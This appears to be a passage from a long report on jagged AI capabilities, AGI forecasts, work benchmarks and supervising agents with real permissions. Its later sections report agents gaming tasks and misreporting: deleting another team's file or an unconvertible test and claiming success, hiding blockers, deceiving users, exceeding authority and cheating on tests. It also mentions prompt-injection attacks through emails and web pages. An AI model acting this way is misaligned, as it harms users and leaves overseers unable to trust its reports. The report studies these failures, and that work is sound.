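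The direct evidence on research judgement is mixed. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with verifiable outcomes. Faisal reports that in METR's November results no model matched people on open-ended work that requires judgement. Both findings could be right. A model can practise choosing between small experiments, because each one produces a result within hours or days. It gets far less practice at deciding which very expensive training run to start, since a company makes only a few such decisions a year. The third step is plausible for choosing small experiments but largely unproven for choosing expensive training runs.

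### Whether chips or data set the pace

Under Cotra's formula, a hundred times as much labour would make discovery only ten times faster if the number of chips stayed fixed. Even that tenfold speedup assumes that clever planning can make up for a shortage of experiments. If researchers can't tell which ideas work without running large experiments, extra labour will eventually add almost nothing.

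Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers this the main disagreement. In the debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he doubted that better AI could keep making progress with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. The improvement would have to continue through many factors of ten before running out, and he put the chance of this at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years.

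METR's findings count somewhat against him. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a company that has only doubled its pace may not have reached the limit yet. More skilled labour helps while it is scarce, and a shortage of chips becomes obvious only once AI has made labour plentiful, which is the stage the forecast concerns.

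Data is a separate limit. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This probably doesn't help Erdil's case, because the main improvements in data came from filtering existing text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so AI could presumably learn to do it too.

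However, the study covers text that someone had already written. Filtering that text can't supply the unrecorded thinking that Mineault and colleagues want to collect from people, and faster programming doesn't reduce the time needed to collect it.

### From better research to better everything

Patel defends the fifth step by arguing that learning methods developed for one task carry over to others. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also worked for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

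A model can be useful and still have gaps, though. Reasoning has spread, but GPT-6.2 Astra still did far better at research mathematics than at office processes. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work in November, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's general capability index.

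The acceleration at Anthropic is also on well-defined tasks, and it might be smaller on work that is hard to check. If so, using AI to do AI research would for a time make AI more jagged, by improving its best abilities faster than its worst.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave the best reply in his discussion with Erdil. He expects limitations such as AI's need for far more data than a person needs to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated research. AI would then learn flexibly from all kinds of experience, like Sutskever's eager fifteen-year-old, so nobody would have to fix its weaknesses in event planning, shopkeeping and office work one at a time.

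The argument that unevenness will be brief depends mostly on this one improvement, continual learning or something close to it. It is also the sort of research problem that a thousand tireless programmers might solve. Even so, a system that learned as fast as a person would need months to learn what a person learns in months, unless many copies could pool their experience. The fifth step is the least tested of the five, and nobody has yet shown that automated research has repaired a weakness of this kind.

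### How long the forecasters expect the gaps to last

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best people at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

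The AI Futures Project dates several milestones separately. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), an "automated coder" is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it to write software. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for it was mid-2028. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a higher milestone, AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

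METR's report on Anthropic brought these dates forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November. All of them now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

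When forecasters estimate how long AI will take to go from automating coding or research to surpassing experts in every field, they are in effect estimating how long its abilities will remain seriously uneven.

| Forecast | AI takes over coding or AI research | AI reaches the top in every field | Implied interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario | Coding, during 2027 | Superintelligence, by the end of 2027 | Under a year |
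| The same scenario at 65 per cent of its pace | Coding, late 2027 | Superintelligence, mid-2029 | About a year and a half |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Research, probably in 2027 | About an even chance by the end of 2027 | Perhaps half a year |
| Patel, November 2026 | Research, within a couple of years | By 2030 | About a year |

The second row comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The intervals are rough, partly because the milestones differ and partly because the time between two median dates need not equal the median time between the milestones. None of the forecasts leaves much time for a stable period in which AI is a capable colleague with gaps.

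The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on the same report. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new dates, and Patel puts it first among his evidence. If the true acceleration is 1.4 rather than 2, all of these forecasts lose much of their support.

Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Yet by the end of 2027 Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold in the large online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. AI would then have these abilities more than a decade before full automation, with uneven capabilities for much of that time. An interview Patel recorded with Erdil and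 Tamay Besiroglu in 2025 opened with the claim that AGI would take another three decades, so Erdil's view has moved since then.

Recent history somewhat favours the shorter forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. But those predictions were mostly about abilities that were already improving, while the interval in the table depends on the abilities that have improved least.

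### All tasks or all occupations

Surveys of AI experts produce a far larger range, even for questions that sound alike. According to *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), the median forecast moves by more than seventy years when experts are asked about automating all occupations instead of all cognitive tasks.

Occupations should take longer to automate than cognitive tasks, because some, such as plumbing, include physical work. But robotics alone seems unlikely to account for the seventy-year difference if AI that can do all cognitive work is available to design the robots.

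The wording probably affects the answers too. Someone who reads "all tasks" may think of typical tasks, such as writing a report or fixing a program, and notice that AI can already do many of them. Thinking about an occupation brings to mind its awkward parts, such as calming an angry parent or taking the blame when a bridge cracks. Respondents may also think they are being asked whether society would let a machine be a judge or a priest, although the survey question is only whether a machine could do the work.

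If a job has 20 tasks and AI has an independent 95 per cent chance of mastering each one by a certain date, it has only about a 36 per cent chance of mastering all 20 by then. If one general improvement lets AI master many tasks together, as Kokotajlo expects, the chances are not independent and the figure is much closer to 95 per cent. Experts who expect AI to master tasks together will therefore give similar dates for tasks and jobs, while those who expect it to master them one by one will give a much later date for the last occupation.

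## Paid projects and office work

A paid project falls between a single task and a whole occupation. It has several parts, and a client may reject the whole project if one part is bad. In October 2025, researchers published two tests based on professional work, and the leading models did far better on one than on the other.

### Two tests of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. It covers 44 occupations that consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, basing them on their own jobs. The instructions contain everything the model needs to know. Another expert in the field then compares the model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

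The second test comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients on the platform Upwork. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

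| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio and designs |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for Epoch AI. Individual models showed the same contrast. GPT-5, for example, had a win rate of 39 per cent on GDPval but an automation rate of 1.7 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. The projects that AI completed also tended to be cheaper. Manus successfully completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned only $1,720 of the $143,991 that freelancers had charged for all of them, or about 1.2 per cent.

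### Why the scores differed

A model can lose on GDPval with usable work, so a more lenient pass mark there doesn't explain the difference. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts look again at a sample of GPT-5's losses. The experts rated about 29 per cent as bad or catastrophic, and nearly all the rest as acceptable or better than the human version. If that sample is typical, GPT-5 produced usable work on roughly four-fifths of GDPval tasks.

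Task length is a more plausible explanation, since the freelance projects take about four times as long. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026. Models took minutes to produce some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. This suggests that METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software, may not apply to other kinds of work.

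The type of output probably matters more. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval is largely research and writing, while the freelance projects mostly require images, sound or 3D models, where AI is generally weaker. A model can check a report by rereading the text, but to check an animation it has to open the file in the right program, watch the result and notice what looks wrong. Mazeika and colleagues found videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. They judged 46 per cent of the AI deliverables to be of poor quality and 36 per cent incomplete, with some in both groups.

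A small experiment on GDPval supports this explanation. GPT-5 had been leaving black squares in more than half of its PDF files. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed it to convert each page to an image and check it before submitting. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15 to 97 per cent, and the squares disappeared. GPT-5 could already detect the squares but had rarely checked for them, which is a good example of what Aschenbrenner calls hobbling. The instruction helped less with slides, where serious formatting errors fell only from 86 to 64 per cent.

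The set-up also held models back on the Remote Labor Index, but improving it was not enough for the models of early 2026. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The organisers then extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 per cent.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't cover all of office work. Both give the model a complete brief and no chance to ask questions, so even a perfect score on both wouldn't show whether it can find out what a vague client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The Remote Labor Index also excludes tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with people.

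### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

Models have since improved rapidly on the freelance projects. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached an automation rate of 15.8 per cent, about twice that of Opus 4.8. In November, Anthropic published scores of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, about 21.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*).

The gap between the best scores on the two tests grew from 45 points in October 2025 to 70 points in February 2026. By November it had shrunk to at most 59 points, which is what it would be if a model had a perfect score on GDPval.

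The automation rate doubled about every three months, on work that developers can't score with a simple program. This is strong evidence against treating the 2.5 per cent as a sign of a lasting weakness. That pace can't continue for long, because it would take the rate past 100 per cent by the spring of 2027. The last projects may also be much harder than the first, so we can't use the trend to predict when AI will complete nearly all of them.

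Some of the improvement came from the set-up rather than the models. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent as a critic. The Center for AI Safety says agents tend to overrate their own work, so the critic opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends them back until they pass or the budget runs out.

AI critics have limits, however. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3 and 8.3 per cent respectively. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a picture of a redesigned bathroom from its own 3D model. The 3D model was malformed, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead.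 A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, and today's AI judges are bad at using 3D software for the same reason the AI workers are.

### What a given success rate is worth

An employer also has to count the time people spend checking. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a GDPval task takes if a professional tries the model first and redoes the work whenever the result isn't good enough:

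expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, compared with 404 minutes for a professional working alone, and its work took 109 minutes to review. Its win rate was 39 per cent, and the professional would have to do the task in the other 61 per cent of cases. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professional, but it made the whole process only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of the time, the professional would have finished sooner alone.

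Even if every answer were good enough, having to review them all would limit the gain to about 3.6 times. Faster review therefore becomes more valuable as the model improves. The formula somewhat understates the benefit, because the professional could often repair a poor draft instead of starting again. But it leaves out the harm from serious errors that the reviewer misses.

For the freelance projects, the bottleneck is redoing failed work rather than checking it. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a project that had taken a freelancer 28.9 hours, because a bad animation is usually obvious. At an automation rate of 41.3 per cent, a client who gave every failed project to a freelancer would need about 17 hours of human work per project, nearly all of it spent redoing failures. Each hour of human work would then complete about 1.7 times as many projects as it would without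 the model. A real client would need longer to check, since the evaluators had the freelancer's finished version to compare with, but a better model would still help this client much more than faster checking.

### One weak step in twenty

A bottleneck task is a part of a job that a system does badly, which limits its performance on the whole job, like the weak step in Coey's model. If an AI gets each of a project's 20 steps right 98 per cent of the time, it has about a 67 per cent chance of completing the project (0.98²⁰). If its reliability on one step falls to 50 per cent, that chance drops to about 34 per cent (0.98¹⁹ × 0.5). The AI then completes about half as many projects, even though its average reliability per step has fallen only from 98 to 95.6 per cent.

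Multiplying the chances assumes that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. In practice, errors often occur together, because a model that misreads the brief will get many steps wrong. The same number of errors then spoils fewer projects, so the success rate is higher than 34 per cent. But it can't exceed 50 per cent, because a project succeeds only if the model gets the weak step right.

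Checking the work and retrying can help a great deal, depending on how well the check catches errors and whether a second attempt could succeed where the first failed.

| What happens at the weak step | Success at that step | Success of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 34% |
| A perfect check and one retry | 75% | 51% |
| A perfect check and three retries | 94% | 64% |
| A check that catches half the errors, and one retry | 63% | 43% |
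| A perfect check, but the AI repeats its error every time | 50% | 34% |

The last row matters most for the disagreement about AGI. If a model fails at random, more computing power can help by allowing more attempts. If it fails because it lacks an ability, more attempts won't help, and someone has to improve the model or do that step for it. A critic with the same weakness is also likely to approve the error, so the model may never retry.

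### Weakest-link economics

Economists apply similar reasoning to the output of a firm or an economy. Charles Jones of Stanford University argues that when work requires many tasks that can't replace one another, the least productive task limits output, however productive the others become.

Suppose a design firm does ten kinds of task that take equal amounts of time, and AI takes over nine of them completely. If all the staff can do the tenth, they can move to it and the firm can produce up to ten times as much. If only one specialist can do it and she is already busy all day, the firm produces no more than before. How much a gap in AI's abilities limits output depends on both its size and how many people can fill it.

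Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have modeled how automating part of a job affects workers' pay. In their model, the quality of the result is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the others. When AI takes over some tasks, workers can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Their work also becomes more valuable because poor work on the other tasks no longer spoils it. Pay can therefore rise while AI takes over most of a job, then fall when it takes over the last part. A worker whose pay has risen with each new AI model can't safely assume that the next one will raise it too.

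### Twelve work-years in two days

The Cochrane project that Mollick described on One Useful Thing is an extreme example of how small the part left to people can be. It cut about twelve work-years to two days. GPT-4.1 screened more than 146,000 citations more accurately than human reviewers, but a person still had to handle exceptions, such as supplementary files the system couldn't open.

An AI that needs human help may need only a little. If the exceptions took an expert a full week for each of the 12 reviews, the human work would still fall from 12 years to 12 weeks. The research team would still need a person, but it could be smaller.

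These exceptions were also unusually easy to handle, because a missing file is easy to notice. In the 2023 experiment with consultants, by contrast, nothing in GPT-4's answer showed which part a person should take over.

### Mollick's tests of Fable 5.2

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked whether Anthropic's new model was an AGI in the sense this report uses, and answered "almost". Simple errors and invented facts were no longer the main problem, so the remaining gaps were harder to describe.

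Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter to tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning, before the contracts went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and produced a pricing and marketing plan. It estimated the chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent.

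Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped the experiment before the business opened because he was concerned that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet. He suspected that a few hours of human work a week would make it a serious attempt. Three hours a week would be about 156 hours a year, far more than the four hours he had offered. All 15 of Andon Labs' online businesses were losing money, which is another reason not to treat a good plan as evidence that a model can run the business.

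For a second test, Mollick had Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously hard literature course, with 6,000 pages of reading, that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The model made a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works and annotated the poems with Auden's published remarks. It had other agents criticise every word and check the facts against the sources. Mollick found no major errors and thought the project would have taken people months.

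Mollick had asked for something fun, but the first version was an accurate, joyless fifteen-week course with tests. The second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable 5.2 also confidently explained the rhythm and wording of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had identified none of them itself. Its critics and fact-checkers were evidently better at catching false statements than at detecting that the site was dull.

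Mollick had stated the main requirement, although he wondered whether he had failed to specify what he wanted. A human designer might also have needed two rounds of comments, but would probably have suspected that the site was joyless before showing it to the client. The fault resembles the black squares in GPT-5's documents, except that nobody can write a simple instruction for detecting a boring site.

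Mollick also asked for original research on an unsolved question in entrepreneurship. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) reports that on a first reading he thought the resulting paper exceeded what he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. That is high praise for the result of a single request, but second-year students are still learning to do research, so the standard is lower than that of most human experts. A first reading can also miss errors in the data.

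These tests come from one expert's trial and are better evidence of what Fable 5.2 can do on a good attempt than of how often it does that well. Mollick chose the tasks, knew that an AI had done them and had no human work on the same tasks to compare with the AI's. He is well qualified to judge a business plan or a paper on entrepreneurship, but less obviously qualified to judge a course on poetry. Stephen Downes, a writer on online learning, found the demonstration convincing in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) but couldn't afford to use the model enough to test it himself.

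### The same faults at Epoch

Epoch AI found similar faults when it used a fixed standard. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it gave models some of its regular work in October and graded the results as it would an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 per cent of the marks, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

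In one experiment, Astra capped answers at a length too short for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Any researcher could set the cap too low, but the false finding is more serious because it would mislead anyone who read only the report. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one.

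An AI that scores 65 per cent may save less than 65 per cent of the work, because the points it earned may be the easy ones and a person still has to find and fix the faults. But the savings can also rise suddenly once a model is reliable enough at a task. Hong and colleagues removed one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that task. If other tasks follow the same pattern, a firm may see little benefit from several new models in a row and then stop doing a task by hand within weeks.

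For now, a manager could let such a model produce complete drafts and ask someone with good judgement to check, before the details, whether the work suits the people it is for and whether any surprising finding could be a mistake in the set-up. Both faults are quick to fix once someone notices them.

### Physical work

Physical work counts only under the strictest definitions of AGI, but many jobs combine a computer with something to lift, repair or inspect.

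General-purpose language models can now control simulated robots. Hinchcliffe reports that in a test Anthropic ran itself, using two simulated robot arms, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 per cent. These scores suggest that some of what models learn from text, images and code carries over to movement, which favours the forecast that the first AGI would surpass people at every task. But a simulation can leave out worn parts, slippery surfaces and people who get in the way. Retrying is also harder with real objects than with proofs, because a dropped part may be damaged or hold up a production line.

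## Agents with real permissions, and how to manage them

A chatbot mostly produces text that a person then acts on, but the personal agents of late 2026 act for their users, so a mistake can reach a client or a bank before anyone has checked it. An email or a payment can be as hard to undo as a physical mistake.

OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. Since 2 December they have come with a $20 monthly subscription instead of a $100 one. They also act without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

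Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tried one of OpenAI's Dots agents before the launch. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the agent declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's document by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking the budget. Toner had argued that office work is hard for AI because so much of the context is scattered across accounts and systems. Giving an agent access to those accounts solves part of that problem, but it also lets the agent do damage.

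### Goals and permissions

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes a role for the user much like a manager's. The user sets a goal, shares the context, chooses what the Dot can do alone and reviews its work. For an earlier agent, OpenAI warned users against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." That request doesn't specify which messages matter or what the agent may promise on the user's behalf. A better request would be to draft replies to this week's emails from suppliers, without agreeing to any price, and to stop if a message mentions a lawyer.

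People leave such limits unstated because a human assistant already knows most of them. Few human assistants would need a price limit for eggs, for example, but Operator, one of OpenAI's first agents, once spent $31 on a dozen, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people.

Permissions limit the damage when an instruction fails. OpenAI lets users refuse an action, allow it once, or allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account. Some personal accounts also offer "always allow", but members of managed workplaces don't get that option. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), an agent making a purchase never sees the card details, and every payment requires a security check. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user sees the items and the total first, but that OpenAI eventually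 wants agents to have more control.

How often should an agent ask? Asking is worth the interruption if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the person notices when asked, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. Suppose an interruption costs $1 and the person notices 80 per cent of errors. With invented figures for three actions:

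| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss | Expected saving from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| File an email | 2% | $2 | $0.03 |
| Pay an invoice | 1% | $400 | $3.20 |
| Delete a shared folder | 0.1% | $50,000 | $40 |

The agent should ask about the invoice and the folder but not the email. If the person has stopped reading the requests and notices only one error in ten, asking about the invoice saves 40 cents, which is less than the dollar it costs to ask. Asking too often can make people stop reading. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who approves every small change to a planning database asks for a way to approve them in advance. This is sensible, because someone who clicks "yes" all day will probably also approve an important request without reading it.

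The formula depends on *p*, which nobody knows well for an uneven agent. Gans's model of hidden reliability describes this difficulty. The loss is easier to judge, so a user can require approval for any action that would be expensive or impossible to undo, however good the agent's record is.

Strangers can also try to give an agent orders, such as through a web page or an email that it reads as part of its work. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a public contest that the security startup Gray Swan ran in November, only 0.3 per cent of attempts to make GPT-6.1 Terra misbehave succeeded, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Terra is one of the models behind Dots. If that rate held for email, a message sent to a million agents would fool about 3,000 of them. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*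 (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, which would make them easier to reach.

### Cheating and unreported obstacles

A subordinate also has to do the work honestly. "Reward hacking" means satisfying the measure of success without doing the job. Gray Swan tests for it with 25 ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

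The tracker and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give these rates:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Choosing a trusted company isn't enough, since cheating rates among Google's models range from 8 to 63 per cent. A model's average can also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.8 per cent if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one task and never on the other 24. A firm whose work resembled that one task would see much more cheating than the table suggests.

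In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is very hard or impossible. In September, it reported that without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is good evidence for the view that AI's faults will be fixed one by one. But later that month OpenAI scrapped the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Employers can't assume that each release will be at least as honest as the one before.

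In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the models replacing GPT-6 Astra took fewer improper actions than it did in simulated workplace tasks. In two other tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a headline that Astra had become twice as likely to hide coding failures. Without the starting rate, we can't tell whether that was a rise from 1 to 2 per cent or from 20 to 40.

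The omission may cause a manager more trouble. A payment to the wrong supplier appears in the accounts, but a sales forecast that leaves out the missing file looks like any other forecast. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, reduced the omissions substantially. A manager can try the same by asking the agent to list everything it could not find, open or finish.

Results from real work are similar. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent, assigned to convert a set of software tests, deleted a test it could not convert and reported the job as done. At that rate, a team running 50 sessions a day would receive about one seriously misleading report daily. The study appeared in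 August, so newer models may do better.

Agents may also do better in tests than at work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than its predecessor did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that tests become more misleading as models recognise them more, so similar scores for the two models mean OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion is too strong if the models have changed little, but the possibility that tests mislead is a good reason to sample an agent's finished work, as Zhang did, instead of relying on its maker's test results.

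### When persistence becomes a fault

Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI has suggested that excess persistence may explain some of its later cases, though it said it had no satisfying explanation. A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks may treat every obstacle as a problem to solve, including a limit that someone set on purpose.

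Users complain about over-eager agents, which do more than they were asked, more often than about agents that cheat. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, sorted by a language model. About 43 per cent describe over-eagerness, 6 per cent reward hacking and about 3 per cent severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave. It does suggest that users are more familiar with agents doing too much than too little.

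Managers usually praise persistence, which also made AI so good at mathematics, where a failed attempt does almost no harm. But an agent with access to a company's accounts needs a point at which it should give up, such as a time limit, a budget or a second refusal from the same system. It also needs to be allowed to say "I couldn't do this," because an agent told to produce a result whatever happens can't honestly report failure without disobeying its instructions.

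Instructions help restrain agents but are not enough. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks with and without orders not to cheat. The strictest orders cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the orders made four models cheat more often. Limits that matter should therefore be built into the software, like the payment check in ChatGPT Wallet, and not just written in the agent's instructions.

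The same experiment shows why a manager shouldn't look only at results. Without special instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so the pass rate overstated their skill by more than half. The distortion can be much larger. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon rose about tenfold, to more than 270 hours, if METR counted cheating as success.

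Small deceptions may also predict large ones, a warning Cawley (2026) reports in connection with Gray Swan's results in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. This doesn't prove that an agent that fudges a spreadsheet will steal, but a manager who catches an agent in a small deception should at least delay giving it more access.

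### Supervising work beyond one's own skill

Morris and colleagues expect people to trust uneven systems too much, because people see what a system does best and assume that the rest is nearly as good. They infer this from earlier research on automation and don't measure it. The most direct evidence still comes from the consultants, who trusted GPT-4 too much, and the doctors, who trusted it too little. Telling people to be more sceptical would have helped the consultants but hurt the doctors.

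Forlini reports that with Dots, OpenAI now sends different tasks to different models to save computing power. A user who has slowly learned where one model goes wrong can't be sure that the same model will do the next job.

Better agents can be harder to supervise. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10 of every 100 tasks, and its manager catches 9 of them because they are simple. A more capable agent makes errors in only 2 of every 100, but they are subtler, and the manager catches only 30 per cent of them. On average, 1.4 errors now get through instead of 1, even though the agent makes a fifth as many. These figures are invented, but the same thing could happen whenever an agent improves faster than its supervisor.

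People already supervise experts whose work they couldn't do. A hospital board may not include a surgeon, but it can look at results over many years, ask other surgeons and hold someone responsible. Each of these methods works less well with AI. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its leading model within three months, so no model has a long record. A second opinion from a copy of the same model is likely to share its blind spots, as Anthropic found with its AI shopkeeper and AI chief executive. It is also harder to hold a model responsible, because it has no licence to lose.

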